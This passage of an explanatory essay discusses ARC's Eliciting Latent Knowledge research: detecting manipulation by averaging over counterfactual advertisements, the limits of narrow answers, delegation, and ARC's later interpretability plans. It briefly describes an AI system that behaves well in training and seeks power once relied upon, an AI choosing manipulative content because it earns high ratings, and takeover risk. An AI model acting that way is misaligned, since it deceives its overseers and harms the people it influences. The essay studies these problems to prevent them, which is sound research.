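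Narrow answers miss this because the advertisement may work in a way nobody has the concepts to describe. Christiano and colleagues allow a system to attribute such effects to chance, as with the tiny machines that influence Bob's choice of a random number. A narrow answer can reveal that the happy people on camera are really dead, but it can't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. It would also miss a virus that slowly changed someone's values but had few short-term effects.

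The viewer could ask, "Did someone choose this advertisement to make me love paperclips?" That question seems narrow enough, but the viewer would have to think of it, and there are countless other ways to influence a person. The question would also fail if nobody meant to manipulate the viewer, for instance if the system picked the advertisement only because it led to high ratings.

A more ambitious form of elicitation would have the system report any influence people would object to. Christiano and colleagues call this the most straightforward solution but doubt that the training methods they examined could achieve it.

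### Comparing many acceptable futures

Their alternative assumes that manipulation is rare unless someone works to cause it. Before watching anything, the viewer has no strong preference among many harmless-looking advertisements. Nearly all of them would leave the viewer with no special interest in paperclips.

Suppose there are 1,000 such advertisements, and only the marketer's creates an enthusiast. The enthusiast rates a future full of paperclips at 10 and an ordinary future at 0. The other 999 possible viewers rate the paperclip future at 0 and the ordinary one at 7.

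| Whose opinion counts | Future full of paperclips | Ordinary future |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer of the marketer's advertisement | 10 | 0 |
| The average of all 1,000 possible viewers | 0.01 | 6.99 |

The average favours the ordinary future, and nobody has to know how the advertisement works or even that it is manipulative.

However, the comparison has to include advertisements that the marketer could have chosen but didn't. If the system considers only its own options, such as whether to lock the door, the marketer's advertisement will appear in every future it compares. Every possible viewer will then be an enthusiast, and the average rating for paperclips will be 10.

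The system must therefore answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened if someone else had acted differently. Counterfactuals are fairly easy for the system's own actions, because it compares those anyway, but much harder for the actions of an adversary or a future copy of the system, who is also comparing options. The system might know that somebody will try to influence the viewer without being able to list the methods they considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that the abstract reasoning the system uses to predict the adversary's effects would also let it estimate the alternatives. They describe this as plausible but far from certain, and think counterfactuals may well remain an open problem even after narrow ELK is solved.

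Averaging can also make a rare good influence look like a bad one. Suppose people can think clearly only in a certain mixture of air, and most other mixtures slowly drive them mad without obvious symptoms. A system that averaged over many mixtures would treat madness as the proper result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would let other evidence override the average, and would especially give more weight to conditions like those in which people have always lived. They wouldn't give the same weight to what would happen without intervention, because an adversary may already have shaped that.

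This handles the case of the air, but not the case of new ideas. Someone might read an unusual book that convinces them to stop mistreating animals. Few of their possible selves would have read it, and nothing like it existed for most of human history, so both tests count against the book. To accept the book's influence but reject the advertisement's, someone has to decide which ways of changing a person's mind are legitimate. Narrow answers don't settle that question, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reached through their criticism of preferences.

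### What a solution would achieve

Researchers disagree about how much elicitation could help. On the most optimistic view, it could nearly solve the problem of choosing an objective. A system that predicts people very well probably represents what they want, so developers could elicit that knowledge and train another system to act on it. The more kinds of question a system answered honestly, the closer developers would come to being able to do this.

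But "What do people want?" is a much less clear-cut question than "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" A system might also predict behaviour accurately without representing anyone's values, especially if people act mostly on habit. The chain of delegates is an attempt to reach a similar result using only questions the system can answer unambiguously.

One commenter in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* takes the more modest view that elicitation is one component of good human feedback. The commenter adds that more ambitious elicitation would leave less for the other components to provide. If a fact counted as reported only once a person had understood it correctly, elicitation would provide most of what good feedback requires, and a simple method such as training on people's approval might be enough for the rest.

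These views are easier to reconcile than they look, because they differ partly over how much counts as "elicitation". Christiano and colleagues make the elicitation problem easier by asking only for narrow answers, but they then need delegates, separate judges and counterfactual comparisons to cover what those answers leave out.

Even a perfect objective wouldn't ensure that a trained system pursued it. A video-game agent rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the end of the level may learn to run to the end, and keep doing so after someone moves the coin. A more dangerous system would behave well in training because good behaviour is rewarded there, then seek power once people relied on it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their plan wouldn't rule this out. They expect some of the same techniques to help, because both problems require training that favours an honest system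 over another that scores equally well.

The argument that we need narrow answers is stronger than the argument that they are enough. Christiano and colleagues found that people who were generally optimistic about AI expected either that honest answers would turn out to be easy to get, or that weaker systems, which people could still supervise, would help find a safer approach in time. Nobody they spoke to was willing to let AI systems build a complicated factory in Tanzania without knowing whether it was making tiny drones to kill everyone.

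### Desires people would rather not have

A commenter on *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* worries that an AI system might lock in desires that people have but wish they didn't. The commenter admits to having some such desires. Other people, the commenter adds, want to hurt others to get ahead and would resist any attempt to remove that desire. Each of them might have an AI system to help.

Christiano answered that he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, while its actions in the world kept their options open. He thinks people should decide when and how AI takes part in that process, and shouldn't have to accept whatever effect it has on their values because they needed to deploy a system quickly to stay competitive. Every proposal he had seen for AI to replace ordinary moral deliberation seemed really bad to him.

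This is a reasonable answer for people who dislike their own desires. Someone who regrets being quick to anger can delegate to a calmer version of themselves, and the system doesn't need to preserve the anger. It helps much less with a person who reflects for years and still wants to hurt others. That person can choose delegates who agree, while a system gathers resources on their behalf. Other people would have to restrain them through laws, bargaining or force, as they do now, but with much more power on every side.

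### ARC's later work

Christiano and colleagues hoped to return to the delegation proposal in later articles. By 2026 ARC was concentrating on an earlier step. *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced Christiano's return as executive director, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks, meaning accounts of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. ARC would use these explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and use the predictions to define a better training objective.

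The plan keeps part of the reasoning behind narrow questions. Christiano believes developers who could explain a regularity would find it easier to define an objective in terms of its causes. In the SmartVault, for example, they might reward footage of a diamond only when the footage had its usual cause. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this idea recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

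In the same post, Christiano estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. These are personal estimates about ARC's explanations, so they provide little evidence about whether a chain of delegates would work.

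ARC also plans to automate as much of its own research as it can. But a 2026 Anthropic post gives eliciting latent knowledge as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise, unlike tasks where a public benchmark can measure success. The post cites an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks, because people may not notice the AI's mistakes.
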